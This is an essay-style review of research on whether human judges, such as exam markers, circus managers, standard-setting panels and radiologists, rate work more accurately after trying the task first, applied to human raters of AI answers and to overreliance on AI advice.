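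Suto and Nádas (2007), in *The 'Marking Expertise' projects*, compared two groups of markers for GCSE maths and physics, exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. All the markers had a relevant degree, but only one group had experience of teaching and marking. Their marking differed significantly on one of 20 maths questions and two of 13 physics questions, and those differences were small. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 33 questions. All the markers had been to a meeting where the principal examiner reviewed their marking, which had helped the inexperienced group much more than the experienced one.

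Since everyone in that study knew the subject, it couldn't show whether knowing it mattered. Suto and Nádas therefore recruited five groups for a second study, *Towards a new model of marking accuracy* (2008), which used 23 questions from an international biology exam at the same level. After practice marking and checks on their accuracy, everyone marked the same 50 responses to each question. The last column of the table gives the number of marks, out of 1,150, that differed from the principal examiner's, calculated from the rate of agreement.

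| Markers | Number of people | Exact agreement with the principal examiner | Marks that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 8 | 94% | 69 |
| Biology teachers, new to marking | 9 | 92% | 92 |
| Biology graduates | 8 | 89% | 127 |
| Graduates in other subjects | 9 | 88% | 138 |
| People with no university education | 7 | 87% | 150 |

Markers with no university education disagreed with the principal examiner about twice as often as experienced examiners did. But markers with a biology degree agreed with the principal examiner only one percentage point more often than markers with a degree in another subject. On 13 of the questions, markers only had to match or scan for simple items, and every group almost always agreed with the principal examiner. Nearly all the disagreement came from the other ten questions, where markers had to evaluate what the candidate had written.

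The experienced examiners were also more highly educated, so the table doesn't show on its own that experience of teaching and marking matters most. When Suto and Nádas modelled the ten harder questions, the best predictor of agreement was a marker's highest level of education in any subject, followed by education in biology, teaching experience and marking experience. They suspect that marking well depends mainly on being able to follow instructions and read the mark scheme as its author intended. Each group was so small that the order of the predictors could easily be different in another sample.

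*The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) found a similar pattern with more markers. In this study, 97 GCSE English examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 undergraduates studying English and 82 studying other subjects marked 199 partial English exam scripts. Overall, the four groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but no more consistent than the trainee teachers. Some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners, so background didn't reliably predict how well an individual would mark. Certain questions were harder for some groups than for others, and obvious features such as the number of marks available didn't predict which ones.

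Experienced and inexperienced judges can still differ on questions that call for more interpretation. In *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, Royal-Dawson and Baird had 57 people with English degrees mark the same 98 pupils' papers from a national English test for 14-year-olds. The markers' teaching experience ranged from none to several years. The average correlation between a marker's total scores and the chief marker's was 0.89 for those who had never taught and 0.92 for experienced markers. The groups did not differ significantly on the general reading and writing papers. The gap was wider on two tasks about Shakespeare, where the correlations for markers who had never taught were 0.78 for reading and 0.74 for writing, compared with 0.86 and 0.80 for experienced markers.

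The graduates could presumably have answered a Shakespeare question meant for 14-year-olds, so a lack of task skill is unlikely to explain their lower scores. Whitehouse (2019) suggests in *Examiner characteristics* that the teachers had an advantage because they knew how schools taught the plays. If so, it helped to know what a good answer from a 14-year-old looks like, in addition to being able to write a good answer. A professional programmer rating code that an AI wrote for beginners could have the same difficulty.

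Markers whose scores correlate highly can also disagree about many individual cases. In Royal-Dawson and Baird's study, the chief marker and the other markers gave a pupil the same overall level only 61% of the time, although they were within one level almost 98% of the time. A group of markers can therefore be good at ranking pupils and still often put them on the wrong side of a boundary. The same would be true of raters who had to accept or reject an AI's answer.

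Whitehouse also describes an analysis that comes close to testing whether judges need experience with the exact item they are judging. Candidates in an English literature exam chose one essay question from 18, each about a different text, and answered it for up to 40 marks. Examiners who taught the text a candidate had chosen were no closer to a senior examiner's marks than examiners who did not. But examiners who taught more of the texts were closer, by an average of 0.27 marks for each additional text. Whitehouse suggests that teaching several texts shows examiners which skills an answer to any of the questions requires, while those who teach only a few may hold on to their favourite readings.

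Teaching a text is different from attempting an exam question about it. The analysis also used ordinary marking data, so examiners who taught more texts may have been better in other ways, although the model adjusted for question difficulty and answer quality. The result fits the worry that someone who knows one solution well may undervalue others, and it suggests that varied practice would help raters of open-ended work more than attempting the item itself.

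### What a mark scheme can replace

The differences between exam markers are much smaller than the gap Kruger and Dunning found between weak and strong students who graded classmates' grammar tests. The most obvious reason is that the students had no answer key, while exam markers have a mark scheme, which for many questions is a reference answer with instructions. Someone who doesn't know what an enzyme does can still check whether a candidate wrote the words in the scheme. The results within the biology exam support this explanation. Markers' backgrounds made almost no difference where the scheme determined the mark, and more difference where markers had to use some judgment.

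The studies differ in ways that weaken this comparison. Kruger and Dunning chose their graders from the top and bottom quarters of a class, while the exam researchers did not test whether their markers could do the questions. Many of the non-graduates in the biology study may have been able to answer questions meant for 16-year-olds. Pupils across a country also vary more in ability than students at one university, which makes high correlations easier to achieve. Even so, raters who can do the task are probably much more useful to a developer who has no trusted reference answers than to one who does.

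The markers had also received training in how to judge, and several studies in Meadows's review suggest that this training matters more than markers' backgrounds. In one, experienced teachers of English as a foreign language and lay native speakers scored writing tests, and half of each group had been trained. The trained markers agreed with one another more than the untrained ones did, whether or not they were teachers. In another, people without the usual qualifications marked essays for admission to American business schools. Several were as accurate as experienced markers before training, and the group's accuracy improved significantly with it. Native speakers and university graduates can write English, so both studies compare people who can do the task but differ in their experience of judging. The studies therefore don't show that training can make up for being unable to do the task.

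Training also affects strictness. Meadows cites several studies in which inexperienced markers were harsher than experienced ones, and in one of them the difference disappeared after training, although other research found no link between experience and harshness. Heinen's sports students may therefore have given low scores because they were new to judging, rather than because they could do the vault. Exam boards can correct for a marker who is always harsh by adding marks, but they can't correct for one who is inconsistent. A developer could likewise adjust for raters' strictness, but not for raters who can't tell better work from worse.

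Different kinds of experience can also lead people to notice different faults. Meadows describes a test of spoken Japanese for Australian tour guides. Language teachers and assessors from the tourist industry scored it equally strictly overall, but the teachers were harsher about grammar, vocabulary and fluency, and the industry assessors about pronunciation. Neither group was wrong, so choosing raters with a certain skill may change which qualities earn high ratings as well as how accurate the ratings are.

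If background is such a weak guide, the obvious alternative is to test raters on a sample of the work. *The interrelations of features of questions, mark schemes* summarises a study in which the amount of training a marker had needed to reach an acceptable standard was the best predictor of their later agreement with the correct marks, ahead of education, teaching experience and marking experience. In Suto and Nádas's physics exam, markers who were accurate on the simple questions also tended to be accurate on the complex ones. Asking raters how confident they are would be much less useful, because among the physics graduates with no experience, the more confident markers were less accurate.

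### What else skilled judges have

None of these comparisons can show that the skill itself makes someone a better judge. People who learned a beam skill chose gymnastics, had coaches who pointed out their faults, and probably care more than others about whether the scores are right. Pizzera's analysis controlled for experience of watching and judging, but people with equal experience can still differ in knowledge and motivation. The football players and wheelchair-using fans had lived very different lives, and would have done so even if they had watched the same number of matches.

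Selection also confounds these comparisons. Exam boards re-employ reliable markers and drop unreliable ones, so long-serving markers would be more accurate than beginners even if nobody improved with experience. Gymnastics judges may likewise earn higher licences by judging accurately. If so, the greater accuracy of the higher-licensed vault judges is little evidence of what they learned in training. Similarly, if an AI developer found that the raters most skilled at a task were also the most accurate, teaching the skill to other raters might not make them as accurate. The developer could find out only by choosing at random which raters to teach.

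## Experiments in which people tried a task before judging others

Choosing at random who tries a task removes these differences in background and motivation. The experiments closest to this design asked people to forecast which ideas would be popular, recognise a movement, or estimate how hard a problem would be for someone else. None asked people to grade answers as right or wrong, so their results apply only partly to raters of AI work.

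### Inventing ideas before ranking other people's

Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, studied who can best predict whether a new circus act will succeed. Performers usually create the acts, and managers decide which ones go into a show. The study included 339 circus professionals: 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 who did both jobs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* describes the procedure. Each professional watched ten videos, drawn at random from a pool of 100, and estimated what percentage of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see the performance. Berg also collected forecasts from 150 people outside the circus. To measure the acts' actual popularity, he had 13,248 members of the public each watch one video and rate it on a seven-point scale. They could then share it or give the performers some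 of a small cash bonus.

Creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did, and people who did both jobs fell in between. Managers were no more accurate than the public overall, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that the public beat them on one measure. Managers tended to undervalue unusual acts. Some of those acts flopped, but others were among the biggest hits in the study. Creators were better at spotting the hits.

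Creators were poor judges of their own acts, however. Grant (2017), who supervised Berg's doctorate, says in a talk that creators ranked their own video about two places too high in a set of ten. Berg told Abrahams (2021) that managers judged these acts better than the creators themselves did. The best judges were therefore creators judging other people's acts. This suggests that practice on similar problems might help raters more than attempting the item itself, which would give them an answer of their own to favour. But a rater who has spent five minutes on a maths problem has much less reason to be attached to the result than performers, who have their careers invested in their acts.

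Berg did not assign people to be creators or managers, so the circus study has the same weakness as comparisons of gymnastics judges or exam markers. Lee (2016) notes in an article for Stanford's business school that most of the managers had previously been creators, so the study does show that having once had the skill was not enough to judge well. The managers' judgment may have declined when they stopped making acts, or circuses may promote performers with more conventional tastes.

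A laboratory experiment ruled out the second possibility. Berg randomly assigned people to be creators, who thought up new products, or managers, who described criteria for evaluating new products. Everyone then ranked four other product ideas by predicted success with consumers. Berg had already tested the ideas on consumers, so he knew the correct order. The creators were significantly more likely to put the best idea first.

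The size of the effect is less certain. A consultancy's blog post, borisgloger's *Who Recognizes the Truly Good Ideas*, reports second-hand that over a thousand adults spent six minutes in their roles, and that the creators had a hit rate of 77% and the managers 51%. If these figures are right, and each group had about 500 people, the true difference is probably between 20 and 32 percentage points.

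But the best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so the result is ambiguous. Thinking up products may have helped people recognise a good idea, or it may just have made them like unusual ideas more. If it only changed their taste, they would have done worse had the novel idea been a bad one. Suppose one group picks the novel idea 77% of the time and another picks it 51% of the time, whether or not it is the best. The first group will be 26 points more accurate when the novel idea is best. When a conventional idea is best, the first group can be right at most 23% of the time, and the second up to 49%. As with strictness, a general shift in taste can look like better judgment if the test includes only one kind of case.

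A general shift in favour of new ideas could still be useful if most people start out too wary of them. The Association for Psychological Science cites experiments by Mueller and colleagues in which people facing uncertainty were biased against creative ideas, which made it harder for them to recognise one. In the circus study, creators were better at predicting which novel acts would succeed, which is some evidence that they did more than favour novelty. An experimenter could settle the matter by assigning the roles at random and including novel ideas that consumers disliked.

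The comparison between the two roles also doesn't show whether creating improved people's judgment or listing criteria made it worse. Berg's explanation allows for both. He argues that creators begin with divergent thinking, searching for many possible ideas, while managers go straight to convergent thinking, evaluating ideas by what they already know. Many raters of AI work also start from a list of criteria. If the list made judgment worse, a developer might do better to change the instructions than to add practice.

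Grant recommends brainstorming for a few minutes before judging other people's ideas, but on an unrelated subject, because people who brainstorm in the same field will "fall in love" with their own ideas. The laboratory experiment doesn't support that restriction. The creators in that experiment invented products before judging products, and still did better than the managers. However, they didn't have to rank their own ideas against the others, which is the task the circus creators got wrong.

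People can also underrate their own work. *When silver is gold* (Berg, 2019) reports five experiments in which people ranked their own rough ideas before developing them. They tended to rank the most promising idea too low. So someone who has produced several answers to a problem may not know which of them is best.

Berg's results are most relevant to ratings meant to predict what users will like, such as ratings of stories, slogans or designs. In these tasks, the public's reaction is a reasonable ground truth, and an unusual answer may deserve more credit than raters give it. The results are less relevant to checking proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on an audience.

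### Learning a movement without seeing it

People who practise a skill usually watch themselves and others do it, so their judgment could improve because of the watching. In *Nonvisual motor training influences biological motion perception*, Casile and Giese (2006) separated practice from watching by blindfolding people while they learned a new movement.

Participants first took a visual test of how well they could recognise several patterns of walking from point-light displays, which show a moving body only as a set of dots. They then put on blindfolds and learned an unfamiliar way of coordinating their upper bodies, guided by touch and spoken feedback. The movement matched one of the patterns in the test, but they never saw it during training. When they retook the test, they had improved at recognising that pattern in particular.

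People were blindfolded during the training, so they could not have learned the movement by watching it then. Repeating the test doesn't explain their selective improvement either, because familiarity with the displays should have helped with the other patterns too. Something about performing the movement, or about the guidance people received while performing it, must have made it easier to recognise.

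Recognition after training also correlated strongly with how accurately people performed the movement. This fits the idea that a rater learns little from an attempt that goes badly. It is weaker evidence than the main result, because Casile and Giese could assign the training but not how well each person learned. Someone with a good sense of how bodies move might be better at both performing the movement and recognizing it.

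Doing a task can improve perception even without watching. Raters of AI work can usually look at examples, however, so a developer needs to know whether trying the task as well helps them more than looking alone. An experiment on drawing suggests that it may not. *What the visual system can learn from the non-dominant hand* compared people who practised drawing shapes with their left hands and people who only looked at the shapes. Both groups became better at telling shapes apart, and the drawing group improved no more than the other. Practice with the right hand gave similar gains, although people had much better control of it. The results don't show whether one kind of training has longer-lasting effects.

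The two findings are compatible. Doing a task may teach people something they could also learn by looking, so it would help most when they have nothing to look at. For a rater, looking would mean studying worked solutions, which usually takes less time than producing them. But neither experiment asked people to judge quality. Recognising a movement means telling it apart from other movements, which someone could do perfectly without knowing whether it was performed well.

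### Solving a puzzle before judging its difficulty

In *Adult Egocentrism* (Kelley and Jacoby, 1996), people rated how difficult anagrams would be for others. Some saw only the scrambled letters and had to solve each anagram before rating it, while others saw the solution next to the letters. Ratings from the people who solved the anagrams first better predicted how hard others found them.

The likely reason is that people who solve an anagram can judge its difficulty directly from how long it takes them. People who see the solution have to rely on a theory instead, for example that long words or odd arrangements of letters are harder. The curse of knowledge also affects them, so "fscar" looks simple to anyone who has just read "scarf".

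Kelley and Jacoby also showed that trying a task can mislead people about how hard it is for others. Before the anagrams, people read a list of words that included some of the solutions. They solved those anagrams faster and thought it was because the anagrams were easy, when it was because they had read the solutions. They therefore rated them as easier for others, who would not have read the list.

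A reference answer could therefore help a rater catch wrong answers but make the problem seem easier than it is. A rater who needs to judge both correctness and difficulty could attempt the problem before looking at the reference answer. Practice could create the same illusion of ease as the word list. After an hour of similar problems, a rater may solve the next one quickly and underestimate how easily a beginner, or an AI, could go wrong on it.

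### Examination panels that answer the questions first

Professional examiners have also had to decide whether to show judges the answers. They often set pass marks with the **Angoff method**, in which a panel of experts estimates what percentage of barely competent candidates would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is based on the average of these estimates. Panellists typically see the correct answers as they work.

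In *Is an Angoff Standard an Indication of Minimal Competence of Examinees*, Verheggen, Muijtjens and colleagues (2008) asked 13 psychiatry registrars, who are doctors in specialist training, to answer 120 medical school exam questions without an answer key and estimate what percentage of borderline students would get each one right. The registrars did the two halves of the set six months apart. Their estimates averaged 55% for questions they had answered correctly and about nine percentage points lower for questions they had got wrong.

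Verheggen and colleagues conclude that panellists' own knowledge affects their estimates. But a question that a registrar gets wrong is probably harder for students too, so a good judge should give it a lower estimate. The analysis did not compare the estimates with students' actual results, so some or all of the nine points may have been justified. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) found reason to think that panellists can lower their estimates too much. They suggest that questions on unfamiliar material seem harder to a panellist than they are, which could lower the pass mark.

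The registrars also differed in how demanding they were. On the questions they could answer, one registrar expected 27% of borderline students to be right in the first set and 22% in the second, while another expected 69% and 74%. About three-quarters of the variation in these averages came from lasting differences between registrars. Answering the questions had not made their standards agree, so a developer who asked raters to attempt each item would probably still have to correct for differences in strictness.

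Verheggen and colleagues give arguments for and against showing panellists the answers. If the answers are withheld, an estimate depends partly on whether the panellist happened to know the answer, so a different panel might set a different pass mark. Showing the answers might make the estimates more consistent but less accurate, because panellists who would have been wrong can reason backwards from the answer and underestimate the difficulty. As a compromise, they propose withholding the answers and adjusting the estimates for questions that a panellist got wrong. They also recommend choosing panellists who could answer every question, although Kelley and Jacoby's result suggests that people who find everything easy may be poor judges of what others find hard.

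A larger study, Peabody's *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges* (2014), measured accuracy directly. It analysed the work of 168 physicians who had passed a certification exam with high scores. They each answered 120 questions and estimated what percentage of borderline candidates would get each one right. After each estimate, they saw the correct answer and a percentage calculated from past exam results, and could then revise their estimate. The average correlation with the calculated percentages was 0.60 for their first estimates and 0.67 for their revised ones.

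The small improvement is surprising because the feedback was the number the physicians were trying to estimate. Anyone who copied it every time would have had a correlation of 1, yet ten of the physicians ended up with a lower correlation than they started with. Peabody defends them by arguing that panels usually tell their members to use such figures to supplement their own opinion. Still, the physicians seem to have anchored on their own first estimates.

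Physicians changed their estimates more after answering a question wrongly. On the easier of two sets of questions, they changed their estimates by an average of 4.6 points after a wrong answer and 1.0 after a correct one. On the harder set, the averages were 5.3 and 1.8. This may be partly because their first estimates were further off on the questions they got wrong. But we would also expect this difference if learning that they had failed made people less sure of their own impressions.

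In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, by contrast, people with a wrong answer usually kept it even when an AI disagreed. Unlike Peabody's physicians, they did not know they were wrong. An attempt may therefore help more if raters learn how well they did before they start judging. Developers can easily arrange this for practice problems with known solutions. It is harder for the item being judged, because a developer who already had the right answer would have less need for the rater's opinion.

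The two panel studies show how people use their own successes and failures, but not whether answering first made their estimates better, because neither study had a comparison group that made estimates without answering first. Only Kelley and Jacoby's experiment made that comparison, and it used anagrams rather than professional knowledge.

### Using difficulty to judge correctness

A rater who knows how hard a question is can use that to decide how suspicious to be of an answer, although difficulty alone doesn't show whether the answer is right. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, while a rater is right on 70% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. Each question has three equally likely wrong answers, and within each level of difficulty the rater's errors are independent of the AI's. The table shows the chance that the AI is right, depending on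 whether its answer matches the rater's own.

| | Answers match | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 99% | 86% |
| Hard question | 70% | 63% |

In this example, the difficulty of the question matters more than whether the answers match, so the rater should have more confidence in an answer they disagree with on an easy question than in one they agree with on a hard question. If accepting a bad answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a good one, the rater should reject any answer with less than a 67% chance of being right, and only mismatches on hard questions fall below that threshold. A rater who couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones would estimate a 70% chance that the answer is right after any mismatch, and would accept every answer.

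A rater's sense of which questions are hard for people helps only if the AI tends to fail on those questions. A model might solve a difficult integral and then miscount the items in a list. If its errors were unrelated to what people find hard, raters might look for them in the wrong places.

A developer who wants to know how hard the questions are for people may also learn more by counting how many people solve them than by asking for opinions. *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (2020) notes that results from fewer than ten test-takers can track true difficulty better than expert judgment does. To see roughly why, suppose an average of 60% of candidates get each question right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between questions. The results of nine typical candidates would then correlate at about 0.80 with true difficulty,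 and the results of three at about 0.61, which is roughly the level of an average physician's first estimates in Peabody's study.

On the same assumptions, a single candidate's right or wrong answer correlates at only about 0.41 with an item's true difficulty. A rater who attempts the item learns a little more, because they also notice how long it took and where they got stuck. But one person's experience is a small sample, so a developer could learn more by pooling several raters' results on the same item than by having each rater use only their own.

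## Experiments in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest way to make raters attempt an item is to hide the AI's answer until they have given their own. Researchers have tested this with doctors reading scans and with members of the public making quick decisions. Most hoped to reduce overreliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) without increasing underreliance (rejecting the AI's answer when it is right).

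People in these experiments make a decision with an AI adviser instead of rating the adviser's work. When a question has only two possible answers, though, the decision is much like a rating, because people accept or reject the AI's answer when they choose their final one.

### Accepting fewer wrong answers, and fewer right ones

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for 75% of the meals. When the advice was wrong, it was to replace an ingredient other than the main source of carbohydrate.

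Some people saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation straight away. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. In the first, they answered without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, it appeared only if they clicked a button. Only the first design counts as an item attempt, because it required an answer before the suggestion appeared.

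The three designs together reduced overreliance. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had to think first. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so wrong advice still made people much less accurate.

Across all the meals, people were about equally accurate whether they saw the suggestion straight away (56%) or had to think first (57%). Since the designs that made people think first helped when the AI was wrong, they must have lowered accuracy a little when it was right. The published averages imply that people who had to think first found the right ingredient on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion straight away.

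These figures pool the three designs, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs, but only about 45 people used each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Someone who waits 30 seconds may also form an answer without committing to it, or look away from the screen.

The benefit also depended on whether people said they enjoyed hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who did made both choices correctly 2% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 11% if they had to think first. For everyone else, the figures were 3% and 6%, and the difference was not significant. This is a concern for paid rating, where a rater in a hurry could enter any answer just to reveal the AI's.

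Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested answering first on its own. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The researchers counted as correct the majority view of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image earlier. The AI was right on 94% of the findings. Eleven radiologists saw its conclusions alongside the X-ray. The other eight made their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's conclusions.

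The radiologists who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the others. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays, which left little to disagree about. When the AI reported that a finding was present, those who answered first agreed 65% of the time and the others 71%.

Radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Fogliato and colleagues show this for the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the ground truth is most reliable. When the AI was wrong about these findings, the radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time and the others 62%. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Over all 33 findings, accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others. The groups were so small that chance could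 explain any of these differences in accuracy.

The order made little difference for findings that needed immediate medical care. When the AI reported one of these, 65% of the radiologists who answered first agreed with it, compared with 67% of those who saw the AI's answer first. For less serious findings, the figures were 65% and 76%. The radiologists may have checked carefully for serious problems whatever the AI said. If so, requiring raters to answer first helps most when they would otherwise have paid little attention.

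Earlier experiments with members of the public also found little effect. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found in 2019 that making a prediction before seeing an algorithm's recommendation raised accuracy only slightly. In 2021, Fogliato and two other researchers ran a similar experiment and found no difference in accuracy and no sign of anchoring on the algorithm.

### How often people change a first answer

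A first answer can help only if people weigh it sensibly against the AI's. The veterinary radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's, including about 5% of those that conflicted with it. They also wanted a colleague's opinion less often when they had identified something the AI had not reported (6% of the time, compared with 11% for the radiologists who saw the AI's conclusions from the start). This difference may be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people treat a question as closed once they have answered it.

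In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to look for prostate cancer in 75 MRI scans, first alone and then with an AI's diagnosis. On average, a radiologist's first diagnosis differed from the AI's on 22.6 scans, and the radiologist changed 4.6 of those diagnoses, or 20%, after seeing the AI's. When the radiologists overruled the AI, they were right only 44% of the time, so they would have been right more often if they had accepted its diagnosis. Their average accuracy rose from 63.2% alone to 66.2% with the AI, still below the AI's 69.3%.

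The largest collection of such results is *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, which combines six studies. In these, more than 300 medical professionals interpreted knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces or endoscopy videos, and then saw advice from an AI that was usually about 80% accurate. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 28% of the time and otherwise kept their own. The rate of switching ranged from 13% for radiologists reading knee scans to 44% for orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays. In five of the six studies, when people started with a wrong answer and the AI then showed them the right one, they kept their own more often than they switched.

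The advice still raised their accuracy, by 3.5 percentage points in the main analysis of Cabitza and colleagues, although the paper's summary gives a gain of two points. Accuracy rose even in two studies where the AI was less accurate than the average participant. Switching at random to a weaker adviser's answers would tend to lower accuracy, so these people must have been somewhat selective. They may also have noticed something new on a second look at the case, which could have helped them even without advice.

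Everyone in those six studies answered first, so the results cannot show that answering first made people stubborn. They might have resisted the AI just as much if they had seen its answer at the start. The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed help somewhat, because people's first answers came from different sources. Across all ten, people who disagreed with the AI mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right.

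In three of the datasets (deepfake videos, predictions of rearrest and one set of skin lesions), people answered each case just before they saw the AI's advice. Doctors made their unaided diagnoses in a separate phase for another set of skin lesions, and at least two weeks earlier for two sets of colonoscopy videos. In the other four datasets (news headlines and reviews of hotels, books and beer), the unaided answers came from different people than those who saw the advice. Berger and colleagues estimated how often people had accepted advice for these four by comparing the two groups' answers.

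Only three of the ten datasets therefore test what happens when someone gives an answer and immediately sees it contradicted, but Berger and colleagues report the same tendencies in all ten. This suggests that people resist contrary advice even when they haven't just committed to an answer, and that giving a first answer is only part of the reason. However, the estimates for the four datasets with separate groups are less reliable because the researchers did not observe whether individuals changed their minds.

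### Showing the AI's answer only when it disagrees

A developer could save time by showing raters the AI's answer only when it differs from theirs, if raters who agree with the AI have nothing to reconsider. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tried this in the last of three experiments in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*. Eighty-six people looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the AI's answer visible from the start. For another 40, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, in which case they could change their own. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. The other two experiments let people ask for the AI's advice or for extra information about it, but did not require them to answer first.

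People were right on 93.2% of pairs when they answered first and about 92.3% when they saw the AI's answer from the start, not a significant difference. Both were significantly higher than their accuracy without advice. They were far more willing to change their answers than the doctors were. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 59% of the time if the AI was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong.

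In a study by Kokje and colleagues, people ended up with the AI's answer more often when they answered first than when they saw its answer from the start. When they answered first, they rejected 4.3% of the AI's right answers, compared with 6.0% when they saw its answer from the start. They also ended up with the AI's wrong answer on 38% of the pairs it got wrong, compared with 28%. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people follow advice less once they have formed their own judgment. That is true of the pairs on which advice appeared, but the study was designed to show people who answered first the AI's advice only when they had disagreed with it.

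In about two-thirds of those wrong answers, the person had made the same error as the AI before seeing its answer. The matching model described earlier would predict this, because people who treat a match as a sign that the AI is right have no reason to recheck an error they share with it. In the remaining third, people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The AI got only nine pairs of faces wrong, so a different nine might have given a different result.

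People were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice. Those who correctly changed their minds were no more confident than those who ended up with a wrong answer. A developer who gave more weight to confident ratings would therefore undervalue some of the most useful revisions.

### Better discrimination or more strictness

Attempting an item first is most useful if it helps raters tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Four of these experiments allow a rough comparison of this ability (discrimination) with raters' general tendency to reject answers (strictness).

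Chen and colleagues' first study can be compared with their second, which used the same eight radiologists. At least 30 days after the first study, the radiologists read 100 scans, half of them repeats, and saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own. They had also learned how accurate they and the AI had been in the first study, so the two studies differed in more than the order of the answers.

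In each table cell, the first figure is for people who saw the AI's answer from the start, and the second is for people who answered first. The acceptance rates for Chen and colleagues, and the share of right answers accepted for Buçinca and colleagues, were calculated from their published averages. The figures for Buçinca and colleagues cover all three designs but only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

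| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Strictness (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | 0.22 → 0.49 | −0.47 → −0.19 |
| Fogliato and colleagues, least disputed findings | 96% → 94% | 38% → 34% | 2.06 → 1.97 | −0.72 → −0.57 |
| Kokje and colleagues, faces | 94% → 96% | 28% → 38% | 2.13 → 2.03 | −0.49 → −0.70 |
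| Chen and colleagues, prostate scans | 82% → 80% | 68% → 65% | 0.42 → 0.46 | −0.69 → −0.62 |

Discrimination hardly changed for the X-rays, the faces or the prostate scans. Only the meal task showed a noticeable improvement, which could be due to chance, and the waiting or the button may also have contributed. People became stricter in every experiment except the one with faces, where they became more lenient, probably in part because the procedure never showed them the AI's answer when it matched their own.

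Fifty of the prostate scans appeared in both studies. On those scans, the radiologists' accuracy was 65.7% when they answered first and 64.7% when they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. The difference was not significant.

If answering first mainly makes people stricter, its value depends on how often the AI is wrong. On the least disputed X-ray findings, answering first raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, answering first would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

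In the experiment with meals, the gain was 19 points when the AI was wrong, and the loss was about five points when it was right. The two would balance if the AI were right 79% of the time. It was right 75% of the time, which explains why the overall results were so close.

How much time answering first adds is less certain. The veterinary radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds on an X-ray in either order. But the fastest took little more than a minute and the slowest more than six, so a real difference could have gone undetected in a group of 19. On the 50 repeated prostate scans, the median time was 145 seconds when the radiologists answered first and 116 seconds when they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. But they did the faster version second, when they had more practice with the software and had already seen the scans.

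### Keeping the human answer separate

If people rarely make good use of the AI's answer after giving their own, a developer could keep their first answers and never ask them to revise. Berger and colleagues examined a procedure of this kind, in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer is used. If they disagree, a second person answers without AI advice, and the majority answer is used. The researchers simulated this procedure by pairing up the unaided answers that people had already given in the ten datasets.

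This procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 0.2 points for beer reviews to 6.6 for spotting fake hotel reviews. The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

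The results for disagreements show why. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice directly accepted it 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person still sided with the AI 53% of the time, compared with 20% for people who received advice. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so a second person is likely to repeat the AI's mistake.

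These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.48 for the second person and 0.43 for people who received advice. The second person was therefore hardly any better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and the procedure improved accuracy mainly because the second person sided with the AI more often. This helped because the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. On these averages, the second person resolved 62% of disagreements correctly, compared with 52% for people who received advice. Always siding with the AI would also have resolved 62% correctly, without a second person.

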